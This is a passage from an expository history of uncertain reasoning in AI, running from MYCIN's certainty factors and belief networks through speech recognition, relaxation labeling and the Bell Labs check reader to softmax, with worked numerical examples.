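If you draw a black bean first, jar 2 is impossible and jar 3 becomes more likely. The probability of jar 1 stays at one-third, so the rule "if black, then jar 1" should have a certainty factor of 0. Now suppose you draw a white bean first. This rules out jar 3 and again leaves jar 1 at one-third. If the next bean is black, jar 2 is impossible as well, so you must have jar 1, and the factor should be 1. No single factor is right for both cases, even though jar 1 had a probability of one-third before the black bean in each.

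An author can write separate rules for each sequence of draws, such as "if the first bean was white and this one is black, then jar 1". But this obscures a simple problem, and the number of rules grows with the number of draws. The trouble arises whenever there are three or more competing hypotheses, exactly one of which is true, and at least two pieces of evidence bear on one of them.

In the second counterexample, Mr. Holmes remembers that an earthquake can set off his burglar alarm, so he turns on the radio. Heckerman added two rules to the original three. A newscast about an earthquake supports an earthquake with a factor of 0.9998, and an earthquake supports the alarm ringing with a factor of 0.95. The original rule from alarm to burglary has a factor of 0.99. Chaining these rules in the usual way makes the newscast support a *burglary* with a factor of 0.9998 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about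 0.94, which is as much support as Holmes got from both neighbors' calls.

In fact, the newscast should make Holmes less worried, because an earthquake would account for the alarm. This is called explaining away. When an observed effect has two possible causes, evidence for one makes the other less likely. Detachment fails here because the rule from alarm to burglary is reasonable when the evidence for the alarm is a neighbor's call, but not when it is an earthquake.

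Adding another rule to repair this, "if earthquake, then burglary", with a factor of −0.7, would lower belief in a burglary even when nobody has called about the alarm. In that case an earthquake is no reason to think a burglary less likely than usual, so locality fails too. To get every case right, an author would need a rule for each combination of calls and newscasts, and every additional clue would double the number of rules.

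A related error arises when several pieces of evidence have the same source. Radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands died at Chernobyl are strong evidence if the reporters worked independently and much weaker if all three relied on one telephone interview. Certainty factors give the same result either way. MYCIN's builders had handled such overlaps by hand, grouping related signs into one rule. Heckerman and Horvitz's results show that the problem extends beyond medical rules. An uncertain rule leaves out the circumstances in which it fails, and the circumstances left out of two rules can be connected.

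### Certainty factors as likelihood ratios

Early in 1985, Heckerman was a teaching assistant in one of Shortliffe's courses. Listening to an explanation of certainty factors, he wondered whether they were probabilities in disguise, and tried out a translation that night. The idea uses the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence $e$ is if the hypothesis $h$ is true with how probable it is if $h$ is false:

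$$\lambda = \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \text{not } h)}$$

Bayes' rule is simple when written with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The odds after the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by $\lambda$.

Heckerman's first translation matched MYCIN's arithmetic closely. A slightly different one matches the parallel combination of factors exactly. For supporting evidence it is

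$$\text{CF} = \frac{\lambda - 1}{\lambda}$$

Watson's call, with a factor of 0.5, has a likelihood ratio of 2, because (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Mrs. Gibbons's call, with a factor of 0.9, has a ratio of 10. As independent pieces of evidence, the two calls multiply the odds by 2 × 10 = 20. A ratio of 20 corresponds to a factor of 19/20, or 0.95, which is the same answer MYCIN's formula gave.

The translation also shows that a certainty factor doesn't account for how probable the hypothesis was before the evidence. The same factor of 0.95, a ratio of 20, raises a hypothesis that starts at even odds to a probability of about 95%, but raises one that starts at 1 in 10,000 to only about 0.2%, because its odds go from 1:9,999 to 20:9,999.

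Under the original definition, a certainty factor of 0.95 for such a rare hypothesis would have meant a posterior probability of about 95%. But Heckerman's *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) showed that this definition is inconsistent with the formulas MYCIN used. For example, if a hypothesis has an initial probability of 0.4 and two pieces of evidence have factors of 0.7 and −0.5, the definition gives a final probability of 0.41 when the supporting evidence is considered first and 0.76 when it is considered second. MYCIN's builders wanted the order not to matter, and Heckerman proved that any measure with the properties they had asked for must be a rescaled likelihood ratio.

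Researchers could also now state what the formulas assume. Parallel combination is correct if the pieces of evidence are independent of each other both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. The two neighbors' calls could meet both conditions, but the jelly bean draws meet only the first. Draws from jar 1 are independent of each other. If you don't have jar 1, the probability of a black bean is one-half at first but zero after a white bean, because "not jar 1" now means jar 2. Chaining rules requires a different kind of independence. Going from earthquake to alarm to burglary assumes that, once Holmes knows whether the alarm is ringing, learning of an earthquake doesn't change his estimate of the probability of a burglary. Explaining away violates this assumption, because an earthquake would account for the alarm and make a burglary less likely. Heckerman also showed that the network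 of rules must be a tree, with no two routes from the same evidence to the same conclusion.

These conditions rarely hold in practice. They are also stricter than the assumption that symptoms are independent given each disease, which MYCIN's builders had rejected as unrealistic. Adams had shown in 1976 that much of MYCIN's scheme was equivalent to probability with added independence assumptions, so the builders were still relying on probability, with assumptions they could not see.

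### How a belief network works

A belief network, also called a Bayesian network, makes the assumptions visible. It is a graph whose nodes are variables, such as "burglary" (true or false) or "which jar" (1, 2 or 3). An arrow from one node to another means that the probabilities of the second may depend on the value of the first. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. Each node has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, the nodes with arrows pointing to it. Together, the tables give the probability of any complete state of affairs:

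$$P(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

A missing arrow also represents an assumption that one event does not directly affect another. In Holmes's network, no arrow runs from "burglary" to "Watson's call" because a burglary affects the call only through the alarm. If Holmes suspected that Watson was the thief, he would add the arrow.

The idea of such graphs goes back at least to the geneticist Sewall Wright in 1921, and Pearl developed them for AI in the 1980s. *Probabilistic Reasoning*, a chapter in the standard AI textbook, credits Pearl with its version of the alarm story and puts the earthquakes down to his living in Los Angeles. In that version, a burglary has a probability of 0.001 and an earthquake 0.002, independently of each other. The alarm can ring in four situations:

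| Burglary | Earthquake | Probability that the alarm rings | Probability of the situation and the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.95 | 0.0000019 |
| Yes | No | 0.94 | 0.000938 |
| No | Yes | 0.29 | 0.000579 |
| No | No | 0.001 | 0.000997 |

The last column is the product of the three probabilities in each row, such as 0.001 × 0.998 × 0.94 in the second row. The column adds up to about 0.00252, the overall probability that the alarm rings. The two rows with a burglary account for 0.00094 of it, so if the alarm has rung, the probability of a burglary is 0.00094/0.00252, or about 37%.

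If the owner then learns of an earthquake, only the first and third rows remain, and the probability of a burglary falls to 0.0000019/0.000581, or about 0.3%. This drop follows from the tables, without a separate rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary. If the owner has heard nothing about the alarm, news of an earthquake correctly leaves the probability of a burglary at 0.1%.

Heckerman's tables for Mr. Holmes use different numbers. A burglary has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the alarm often rings for no reason. Watson is twice as likely to call if the alarm is ringing as if it isn't, and Mrs. Gibbons is ten times as likely. With these tables, calls from both neighbors raise the probability that the alarm is ringing from about 1% to 17%, and the probability of a burglary from 0.01% to about 0.16%. The rules gave a burglary a certainty factor of 0.94 on the same evidence, which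 would be badly misleading if read as a probability.

A network is also easier to revise than a set of rules for every combination. In Heckerman and Horvitz's example, Holmes realizes that it is April 1 and that he played a trick on his neighbor the year before. In the network, he adds a node for April Fools' Day with an arrow to "phone call" and rewrites only the table for "phone call". In the rule version, the number of rules doubles. Uncertain knowledge is still less modular than logic, since a new node may require new tables elsewhere, but the arrows show which ones.

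### Pathfinder and QMR-DT

By the mid-1980s, the only strong argument left against probability was that nobody had built a successful expert system with it. Heckerman, Horvitz and colleagues set out to build one with Bharat Nathwani, a pathologist at the University of Southern California. Their program, Pathfinder, helped diagnose lymph node diseases from tissue samples.

The first version combined evidence by a method loosely based on Shafer's theory, and Nathwani thought it performed fairly well. While he was testing it on cases, the group switched it to Bayes' rule without telling him. Heckerman reports Nathwani's reaction in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*: "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

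Heckerman then formally compared three methods, using the same probabilities from one expert in each. The first was Bayes' rule, with features assumed independent given each disease. The second was closely related to MYCIN's certainty factors. Its assumptions cannot hold for so many competing diseases, so its probabilities did not add up to 1 and the program had to rescale them. The third was the method inspired by Shafer. Bayes' rule did best, contrary to a claim at several workshops that the choice of method made little difference in large systems.

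The experiment compared the methods' results with Nathwani's own judgment of each case, not with the patients' actual diseases, so it measured agreement with the expert who had supplied the numbers. It also covered only one field, and the third method was, by Heckerman's account, the work of novices. The experiment therefore shows that the method can matter, but gives little evidence of what a skilled user of belief functions could have achieved.

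Heckerman measured the harm from errors separately from the probabilities. Mistaking a viral infection for cat-scratch disease leads to a few unnecessary weeks of antibiotics, while mistaking Hodgkin's disease for a viral infection can delay treatment until the chance of a cure has fallen from 90% to under 20%. MYCIN's factor for *Pseudomonas* had combined harm and probability in one number. Keeping them separate lets an analyst check the probabilities against outcomes.

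The next version of Pathfinder dropped the assumption that findings are independent given the disease. It covered more than 60 diseases and more than 100 findings, and Heckerman and Nathwani tried but failed to draw the network directly. Nathwani found it hard to say how a finding distinguished among all the diseases at once, but easy to compare two similar diseases. So Heckerman wrote software that let the expert draw a small network for each pair of similar diseases and then merged these networks into one. They used it to build the full network in about 40 hours. A second tool let Nathwani group diseases that a finding does not help to tell apart and give one set of probabilities for the group, which cut the number of probabilities he had to supply from 75,000 to 14,000. Heckerman judged the gain in diagnostic accuracy well worth the additional work. Shortliffe, who had doubted that anyone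 could make formal probability practical at this scale, wrote that the work had convinced him.

QMR-DT was a larger belief network, which its builders at Stanford converted from Quick Medical Reference, an existing knowledge base for internal medicine. *Problem Formulation as the Reduction of a Decision Model* gives its size as 534 diseases, 4,040 findings and 40,740 arrows from diseases to findings. Unlike Pathfinder, QMR-DT allowed a patient to have several diseases at once.

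A finding in this network has about ten possible causes on average, and a full table for ten yes-or-no causes has 1,024 rows. The builders avoided such tables by assuming that each disease present has its own independent chance of producing the finding. Under this assumption, called noisy-OR, ten causes need only ten numbers. If one disease produces a fever with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.9, a patient with both has no fever only if both diseases fail to cause it. The probability of that is 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05, so the probability of fever is 0.95. MYCIN's parallel combination uses the same arithmetic, but noisy-OR goes from causes to an effect instead of from evidence to a hypothesis.

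### The costs

People still had to supply the probabilities in a belief network. According to *Search-based Methods to Bound Diagnostic Probabilities in Very Large Belief Nets*, the knowledge base behind QMR-DT represented about 25 person-years of work. Data could replace some of the human judgment. *An Empirical Analysis of Likelihood-Weighting Simulation on a Large, Multiply-Connected Belief Network* reports that the builders took the prior probabilities of diseases from records of about 192,000 patients discharged from American hospitals in 1984.

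Networks let experts answer questions that they found easier. Rules run from symptom to disease, but physicians prefer to estimate how often a disease causes a symptom. That frequency is a fairly stable property of the disease, whereas the probability of the disease given the symptom changes with how common the disease is and how common others that cause the same symptom are. Nathwani had given Pathfinder's builders numbers in both directions, and kept insisting that those from disease to finding were more reliable. Heckerman's memoir describes using a wheel of fortune to estimate a probability that nobody has measured. The expert adjusts the shaded part of the wheel until a spin seems as likely to land there as the event is to happen. Few people can tell 0.601 from 0.599 this way, but most decisions don't depend on such small differences.

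Belief networks could also require a lot of computation. Finding the probability of one disease by brute force means adding up every combination of the other diseases, and 534 diseases have more than 10¹⁶⁰ combinations. Missing arrows allow many shortcuts, but not always enough. *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases* cites a 1987 Stanford report for the result that exact calculation in belief networks is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast general method. The same paper introduced Quickscore, an algorithm for QMR-DT. Quickscore is efficient when the patient has few positive findings, but its running time roughly doubles with each additional one. For patients with many positive findings, researchers turned to approximations, such as those in *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network*.

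QMR-DT's builders also simplified the medicine by assuming that diseases occur independently, although diabetes, for example, makes several others more likely. When Quickscore appeared, evaluations against the original Quick Medical Reference were still underway, and Quickscore's creator described better accuracy as a conjecture. The evidence that belief networks improved diagnosis therefore comes more from Pathfinder than from the larger QMR-DT.

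### Somebody has to name the variables

To build any of these networks, people must first list its variables. This took careful judgment for Pathfinder. Many lymph-node diseases cause necrosis, or dead tissue, and both its extent and its distribution matter for the diagnosis. Because the two are closely related, the builders merged them into one variable with four values, such as "extensive and multifocal". The program could then calculate what each value implied for every disease.

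Pathfinder could not look at the tissue itself, so a pathologist examined the slide through a microscope, decided whether the necrosis was extensive, and entered the answer. The builders had chosen features that a pathologist could easily recognize, so the pathologist did much of the difficult work of perception before the program received any data. The pathologist's uncertainty was also lost at this stage, because someone who hesitated between "extensive" and "nonextensive" had to choose one, and Pathfinder then treated the choice as a fact.

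The smudge that may be a 1 or a 7 is a simpler example of the same problem. A belief network could combine "near-vertical stroke" and "bar at the top left" correctly, including any dependence between them. But a scanner supplies only the brightness of several hundred points, and no expert can give the probability of a particular brightness at one point if the digit is a 7. Before the network can be useful, somebody has to decide which patterns of points count as a bar, and a program has to find them in the image.

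## Speech and handwriting: keeping alternatives open, 1971 to 1998

Perception takes many steps. If a program that looks for strokes and bars in an image chooses the most likely answer at each step and passes it on as fact, as Pathfinder's pathologist did, errors build up, just as doubt does over a chain of premises that are each only probable. Assuming errors are independent, ten decisions that are each 90% reliable will all be right only about 35% of the time, and ten that are each 95% reliable only about 60%. When errors cluster, more runs are free of them, but committing early still makes the result much less reliable.

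This problem was acute for speech researchers, because speakers don't leave gaps between words and often slur them. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues) gives the example of a listener who can't tell whether a speaker said "till" or "tell", or "rings" or "brings". That leaves four possible phrases, from "till Bob rings" to "tell Bob brings", and the rest of the sentence might show which one is right. A program can therefore score each phrase, keep all four, and choose between them at the end. But two options at each of ten places make 1,024 readings, so designers had to decide how to combine the scores and which readings to drop.

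### Three systems from Carnegie Mellon

In 1971 ARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, started a five-year program in speech understanding. The agency wanted a system that could take connected speech from many speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and a restricted grammar, and misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences. Carnegie Mellon University built several of the competing systems.

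Hearsay-II answered spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts, such as "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" Separate modules for syllables, words and grammar wrote guesses on a shared "blackboard", each with a credibility rating from 0 to 100. A scheduler chose which guesses to extend next, favoring those with high ratings. As with certainty factors, the scale was arbitrary, and the program combined the ratings using ad hoc formulas.

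Hearsay-II shows how unreliable early decisions can be. Its first pass put only about 75% of the spoken words on the list of candidates. When a correct word was listed, it ranked between fourth and fifth on average, competing with about 20 wrong ones. Test sentences averaged seven words, so if the omissions were independent, a sentence of that length would have every word listed only about 13% of the time. The system recovered by using the grammar to predict words that the first pass had missed. Ratings became reliable enough to guide the search only once the program had assembled sequences of several words.

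Dragon, which James Baker demonstrated in 1974, kept every alternative. It used a hidden Markov model, which represents speech as a path through a network of states. A state might be "the pause before the *t* in 'what'". At each time step, perhaps a hundredth of a second, the speaker stays in the same state or moves to another, with a certain probability. Each step also produces sound measurements with certain probabilities. The program receives only the measurements, which is why the states are called "hidden". In the terms of the previous section, the model is a belief network in the shape of a chain.

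The model assumes that the next state depends only on the present one, and that each measurement depends only on the step just taken. Baker (1975), in *Stochastic Modeling as a Means of Automatic Speech Recognition*, used these assumptions to search all the paths at once:

$$\gamma(t,j) = \max_i \; \gamma(t-1,i)\, P(j \mid i)\, P(y_t \mid i,j)$$

Here $\gamma(t,j)$ is the score of the best path that ends in state $j$ at time $t$, and $y_t$ is the measurement at that time. The program tries every state $i$ that could have come just before, multiplies the three numbers, and keeps the best result. It can discard the other paths into state $j$ because what happens next depends only on $j$, so a path with a worse score at that point can't lead to a better complete path. The program therefore stores one path per state, however many sentences the network contains. At the end it takes the best complete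 path and traces it back.

Baker illustrates the network with a language of two sentences, "What did you see?" and "Where did you go?" Suppose the first word fits "where" with a score of 0.6 and "what" with 0.4, while the last fits "see" with 0.9 and "go" with 0.1. A program that commits to the higher-scoring first word outputs "Where did you go?" Dragon multiplies the scores for each whole sentence, which gives 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for "Where did you go?" and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for "What did you see?", and outputs the second. For this to work, the "did" after "what" must be a different state from the "did" after "where", because the model's next step depends only on its present state, so keeping track of more earlier words requires more states.

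Baker tested Dragon on 102 utterances from five tasks, with vocabularies of 24 to 194 words. It got 83% of the words and 49% of the whole sentences right. Reddy reports in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that Hearsay-I, an earlier Carnegie Mellon system, got 55% of the words and 31% of the sentences right over a similar range of tasks. Hearsay-I extended its best partial sentence and backed up when that failed. Dragon was more accurate but ran about five to ten times slower. Baker (1975), in *The DRAGON system*, stressed that Dragon could work despite high error rates in its individual sources of knowledge, as one would hope of a system that doesn't commit early to one interpretation.

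Bruce Lowerre then compared the two systems to find out which of their design choices mattered. This led to Harpy, the subject of his thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976). Like Dragon, Harpy put every legal sentence, with its possible pronunciations, into a single network. The network for the 1,011-word task had 15,000 nodes and took a computer 13 hours to build. But Harpy kept only the paths whose scores were close to the best one so far, a method called beam search. The search was fast when one path was far ahead, but slowed down when the scores were close because Harpy had to keep more paths. It typically had to match only about 3% of the nodes.

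Harpy also dropped Dragon's transition probabilities. It scored a path by adding up how well each piece of sound matched its node, so the grammar could rule out a sentence but couldn't make one permitted sentence more likely than another.

The program ended in 1976 with these results. HWIM was a system from the company Bolt Beranek and Newman.

| System | How it kept alternatives | How it combined scores | Sentences misunderstood |
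|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | All paths close to the best | Added match scores | 5% of 184, from five speakers |
| Hearsay-II | Rated guesses on a blackboard | Ad hoc formulas | 9% of 22, from one speaker |
| HWIM | Rated guesses on an agenda | Bayes' rule, with calibrated ratings | 56% of 124, from three speakers |

Dragon is not in the table because its tests used much smaller vocabularies. *Speech understanding systems* (1977), the program steering committee's summary, gives Harpy's sentence accuracy as 91%. This is compatible with the 5% in the table because Harpy could get a word wrong and still retrieve the right documents.

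Erman and colleagues considered the Harpy and Hearsay-II results directly comparable, since the two systems shared a task and a grammar. Yet 9% of 22 sentences is only two, so the gap in accuracy could easily be luck. The gap in speed is clearer, as Harpy needed about a third of the computation. Erman and colleagues suggested that Harpy was more accurate because it could keep a path through several badly matching sounds, while Hearsay-II had to prune sooner and sometimes discarded the right answer. But Harpy also had better rules for how words run together and had been debugged much more, and nobody separated these effects.

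The results don't show that probability beat improvised ratings either. As a probabilist would recommend, HWIM's designers measured how often each module's ratings were right on test data and combined the ratings by Bayes' rule. HWIM still misunderstood more than half of its sentences, but its task was much harder than Harpy's. Its grammar allowed an average of 196 possible next words at each point in a sentence, compared with 33 for Harpy's.

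### IBM's formula

IBM took up speech recognition in 1972, partly, according to Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, because it worried that customers would run out of uses for faster computers. Frederick Jelinek, who led the group, was an information theorist, and he treated speech like a message sent over a noisy line. The speaker chooses a string of words $W$, the mouth and the microphone turn it into a sound $A$, and the recognizer has to work back:

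$$\hat{W} = \arg\max_W \; P(A \mid W)\, P(W)$$

In words, the best sentence is the one with the highest product of two probabilities, the probability of the sound given the words and the probability of the words. This is Bayes' rule without its denominator, $P(A)$, which is the same for every candidate and so can't change the ranking. IBM called the first factor the acoustic model and the second the language model. The group used hidden Markov models for the acoustic model, as Dragon had, and later hired Baker. *A maximum likelihood approach to continuous speech recognition* (Bahl, Jelinek and Mercer, 1983) describes the statistical models in detail.

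Suppose a speaker says "wait till Bob rings", but the vowel in "till" comes out closer to "tell":

| Candidate | Probability of the sound, given the words | Probability of the words | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait till Bob rings | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| wait tell Bob rings | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

The sound is three times as likely under the wrong sentence, but the right sentence is 400 times as likely in English, so the right one is about 133 times as probable overall. If these were the only candidates, its posterior probability would be about 99%. If the word had sounded more clearly like "tell", the acoustic evidence could still have outweighed the language model. Harpy's method assigned no probabilities to permitted sentences, so it would have chosen "tell" unless its grammar forbade the sentence.

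The hard part was estimating $P(W)$ for real English. Stan Petrick, a linguist on loan to the group, had told his colleagues not to worry, because he would "just make a little grammar". He never did. Instead the group estimated the probability of each word from the two words before it, by counting triples of words in a large body of text. Many perfectly good triples never occur in any given text, and a probability of zero would make it impossible to recognize them. So the group mixed the frequency of the triple with those of shorter sequences:

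$$P(w_3 \mid w_1, w_2) = \lambda_3 f(w_3 \mid w_1, w_2) + \lambda_2 f(w_3 \mid w_2) + \lambda_1 f(w_3)$$

Each $f$ is a frequency in the text, and the three $\lambda$s add up to 1. If a triple has never occurred, but its last word follows the middle one 1% of the time and makes up 0.1% of the text, then weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give it a probability of 0.0031. The model can therefore give an unseen triple a low probability instead of zero.

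All this required machine-readable text, which was scarce. In *Twenty Years of Bitext*, Brown and Mercer (2013) recall that the group first aimed for a vocabulary of 1,000 words. It rejected IBM's manuals, radio scripts in simplified English and a million words of children's books because each used far too many different words. A linguist, Fred Damerau, solved the problem by suggesting laser patents. Later the group found about 100 million words of legal depositions, which IBM had digitized while defending itself against an antitrust suit.

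By 1984 the group had a dictation system called Tangora, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Users had to pause between words, and IBM trained separate acoustic models for each user. Jelinek says the group kept a promise to reach essentially real-time performance that year, but *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. *Acoustic Markov Models Used in the Tangora Speech Recog* (Bahl, Brown and colleagues, 1988) described a real-time version with 20,000 words that needed only about 20 minutes of speech from a new user.

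### What the group gave up

By Jelinek's own later account, the three linguists on loan to the group returned to their old department, though he used to joke that the system improved every time he fired a linguist. The group gave up trying to write down the rules of English, and this had a drawback. In "the books on the shelf are", a model that uses only the previous two words has to predict the verb from "the shelf", so it will prefer "is", an error that any schoolbook grammar avoids.

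Jelinek's group expected grammar to improve its results and tried to bring it back in a form that a program learned from data. In 1987 it commissioned a large collection of English sentences with their grammatical structure marked by hand. It also added the parts of speech of the preceding words to the language model, but this didn't help. The evidence shows only that counting triples beat the grammars anyone had managed to build for this purpose, not that grammar is useless. The statistical approach spread anyway. *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011) calls the move from rules to data at computational linguistics meetings striking and "no longer controversial", but also describes it as one swing in an alternation that goes back to the 1950s.

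Harpy was the only recognizer that met the ARPA program's targets, so the error rates don't support Jelinek's claim that Dragon was clearly the program's best. The claim is easier to defend as a judgment about influence, because Dragon used hidden Markov models, which became the standard method in speech recognition for decades.

Another weakness of IBM's formula is that it returns the best sentence even when the best is bad. The group used the same approach for a program that corrected sloppy typing. While they were showing it to IBM's management, a colleague, Dan Prener, walked in and typed random gibberish. According to Brown and Mercer, the program, which had learned its English from the Canadian parliament, turned it into "Politics costs Canada more than bear hunting." The formula leaves out the denominator, $P(A)$, which is the overall probability of the input, whichever sentence produced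 it. Leaving it out doesn't affect how sentences are ranked, but $P(A)$ would have been extremely low for gibberish, and a program that computed it could have used it as a warning.

### Deleting labels or weighing them

Computer vision went through a similar change. In the early 1970s, David Waltz at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote a program to interpret line drawings of blocks. A line can be a convex edge, a concave edge, the outline of one block against another, or the border of a shadow. Geometry allows only certain combinations of these line types where lines meet. Waltz's program started with every allowed combination at every junction and deleted any that conflicted with all the remaining combinations at a neighboring junction. Each deletion could trigger others, and on clean drawings the process often left a single interpretation.

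This method keeps alternatives open, as Dragon did, but it can't rank them and never undoes a deletion. Suppose the software that finds lines in a photograph misses one. The junction where that line should end now looks like a different kind, so the correct combination of labels isn't on its list. The program then deletes correct labels at neighboring junctions because they don't fit, and the error spreads.

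Azriel Rosenfeld, Robert Hummel and Steven Zucker replaced the deletions with graded weights in *Scene Labeling by Relaxation Operations* (1976). Each line $i$ has a weight $p_i(\lambda)$ for each label $\lambda$, and its weights sum to 1. In the nonlinear version of the method, each round multiplies a weight by a factor for the support it gets from neighboring lines:

$$p_i(\lambda) \leftarrow \frac{p_i(\lambda)\,[1 + q_i(\lambda)]}{\sum_{\mu} p_i(\mu)\,[1 + q_i(\mu)]}$$

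The support $q_i(\lambda)$ runs from −1, when the neighbors' labels contradict $\lambda$, to 1, when they fully agree with it. A label that looks poor at first can recover if the neighbors' labels support it.

Suppose two pieces of a broken line must be either both convex or both concave. The first looks slightly concave, with a weight of 0.4 for convex, and the second looks clearly convex, at 0.9. Support for "convex" on the first piece is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and for "concave" it is −0.8. The first piece's new weight for convex is (0.4 × 1.8)/(0.4 × 1.8 + 0.6 × 0.2), or about 0.86. The second piece also moves to 0.86, so the two now agree.

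If the starting weights come from independent evidence and both labels were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule also gives 0.86. But a second round raises the weight to 0.97 and a third to 0.999, although no new evidence has come in. Each piece now draws support from a neighbor whose weight already depends partly on that piece's own, so the method counts the same evidence twice, as MYCIN could with overlapping rules. Relaxation labeling is a sensible way to find labels that fit together, but its final weights are a poor guide to how likely those labels are to be right. Hummel and Zucker's 1983 theory of the method defines its goal as consistency between labels rather than as a posterior probability.

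### The Bell Labs check reader

At Bell Labs, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained neural networks to read handwritten digits, starting with ZIP codes from the US Postal Service. According to Communications of the ACM, NCR built the technology into its check-reading machines in 1996. LeCun, Bottou, Bengio and Haffner described the system in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998).

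Any step in reading the amount on a check can go wrong. The amount may be in an unexpected place, neighboring digits may touch, and a 1 may look like a 7. So each stage of the system passed on a graph of alternatives. The first stage found several areas that might contain the amount. The next proposed many ways to cut each area into characters, and a neural network then gave every piece a penalty for each character it might be. Another stage removed readings that weren't valid amounts. Finally, the system chose the path through the graph with the lowest total penalty, using the same kind of search as Dragon. LeCun and colleagues could also train the stages together, so that an error in the final amount changed the weights of the neural network.

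Banks considered such a machine worthwhile if it could read half of the checks with no more than 1% errors and leave the rest to people. On 646 business checks that the system classed as machine-printed, it read 82% correctly, got 1% wrong and rejected 17%. The previous system had read 68% correctly at the same error rate. LeCun and colleagues attributed the gain to a bigger network trained on more data as well as to the graphs.

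The penalties were not probabilities, and LeCun and colleagues argued that they shouldn't be. Most pieces the digit network receives are not digits, because most proposed cuts are wrong. If its outputs must sum to 1 for each piece, as softmax outputs do, the network cannot reject every digit at once.

Suppose a sloppy 4 could also be a 9. Read as a single piece, it gets a penalty of 2 for "4" and 2.4 for "9", both good matches. A wrong cut splits it into a meaningless fragment and a vertical stroke. The fragment matches every digit badly, with a penalty of 9 for "1" and 11.2 for the next-best digit. The stroke gets 1 for "1" and 4 for the next-best. The total penalty is 2 for "4" and 10 for "11", so the penalties clearly favor the 4. If softmax first turns each piece's penalties into probabilities, the whole character is a 4 with probability 0.6, the fragment is a 1 with probability 0.9,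 and the stroke is a 1 with probability 0.95. Multiplying the last two gives "11" a score of 0.86, which beats the 4. Normalizing each piece separately lowers the real digit's score because it is ambiguous, and discards the information that the fragment matches no digit well.

One could add an eleventh class for "not a digit". LeCun and colleagues thought this was only a partial solution, because it is hard to train a network on everything that isn't a digit. They recommended leaving the scores unnormalized until the final decision.

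A probabilist can reply that the system in the example normalizes in the wrong place, and that probability theory doesn't require it to normalize there. IBM's formula uses the probability of the sound given the words, and these probabilities don't have to sum to 1 over the candidate sentences. A model of the same kind for digits would give the fragment a low probability under all ten. Another option is to normalize once over complete readings of the check, so that each reading's probability depends on its total penalty and those of its rivals. In the example, this makes the 4 about 3,000 times as probable as "11". John Lafferty, Andrew McCallum and Fernando Pereira developed this idea for labeling text in *Conditional Random Fields* (2001), and cited the check reader among its predecessors.

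A probabilist can also object that a raw penalty is useless for some purposes. A total of 10 may be very good for a long, untidy amount and very bad for a short, neat one, so a bank can't set one rejection threshold for all checks. It also can't weigh the penalty against the cost of paying out the wrong sum. LeCun and colleagues accepted this, so their system decided which checks to reject by estimating the probability that the best reading was correct, based on a comparison with all the other readings in the graph.

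So the two sides disagreed less about the check reader than it first appears. They still differed on whether to normalize when nobody needs a probability. LeCun and others argued in *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (2006) that picking the best answer only requires the right answer to have the best score, and that summing over all possible answers can take an infeasible amount of computation. For a check the sum takes little computation, because the graph lets a program add up the paths as efficiently as it finds the best one. But using a probability over complete readings still means assuming that one of them is right, just as using a digit network's ten outputs means assuming that the image shows a digit.

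## Neural networks as estimators of probability, 1989 to the present

LeCun and colleagues preferred to leave a digit-recognition network's scores unnormalized until the final decision, but most designers of classifiers have since ended their networks with a softmax and treated the outputs as probabilities. Around 1990 several researchers worked out when this is justified. Their results explain how a network can correctly output a probability of 0.7 even though every training label is 0 or 1.

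### Softmax

Softmax raises the number $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score $a_i$, then divides by the total:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

Suppose a network assigns scores of 2, 1 and 0 to three digits. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the outputs are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If every score doubles, the outputs become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The ranking hasn't changed, so the network picks the same digit and makes the same errors, but with more confidence. Counting the network's errors therefore can't show whether its scores are on the right scale. Rescaling the scores is now a common way to correct overconfident networks.

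Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 also give 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because softmax uses only the differences between scores, it discards their overall level, which the Bell Labs check reader relied on.

The name "softmax" comes from Bridle's *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks*, a paper for a 1989 conference. Many networks at the time passed each output separately through a logistic function, which keeps it between 0 and 1 but allows "1" and "7" to both get 0.9. This works for independent yes-or-no questions, but not when exactly one answer is right. Bridle wanted outputs that were positive, summed to 1 and kept the order of the scores. He described softmax as a smooth version of picking the highest score. *Unsupervised Classifiers, Mutual Information and 'Phantom Targets'* (1991) calls the raw scores unnormalized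 log probabilities. In the example, the first score is 1 higher than the second, so the first output is $e$ times the second.

### Why training favors 0.7

A neural network's outputs can be positive and sum to 1 without matching how often anything happens. Training can make them match, even though each training image has one definite label.

Suppose 100 training images look so alike that the network has to give them all the same output. Their writers meant 70 of them as 7s and 30 as 1s. Let $q$ be the output for "7" and $1-q$ the output for "1". The usual training penalty, called cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the output for the correct label, so the average over the 100 images is

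$$L(q) = -0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln(1-q)$$

The lowest point is where the slope is zero:

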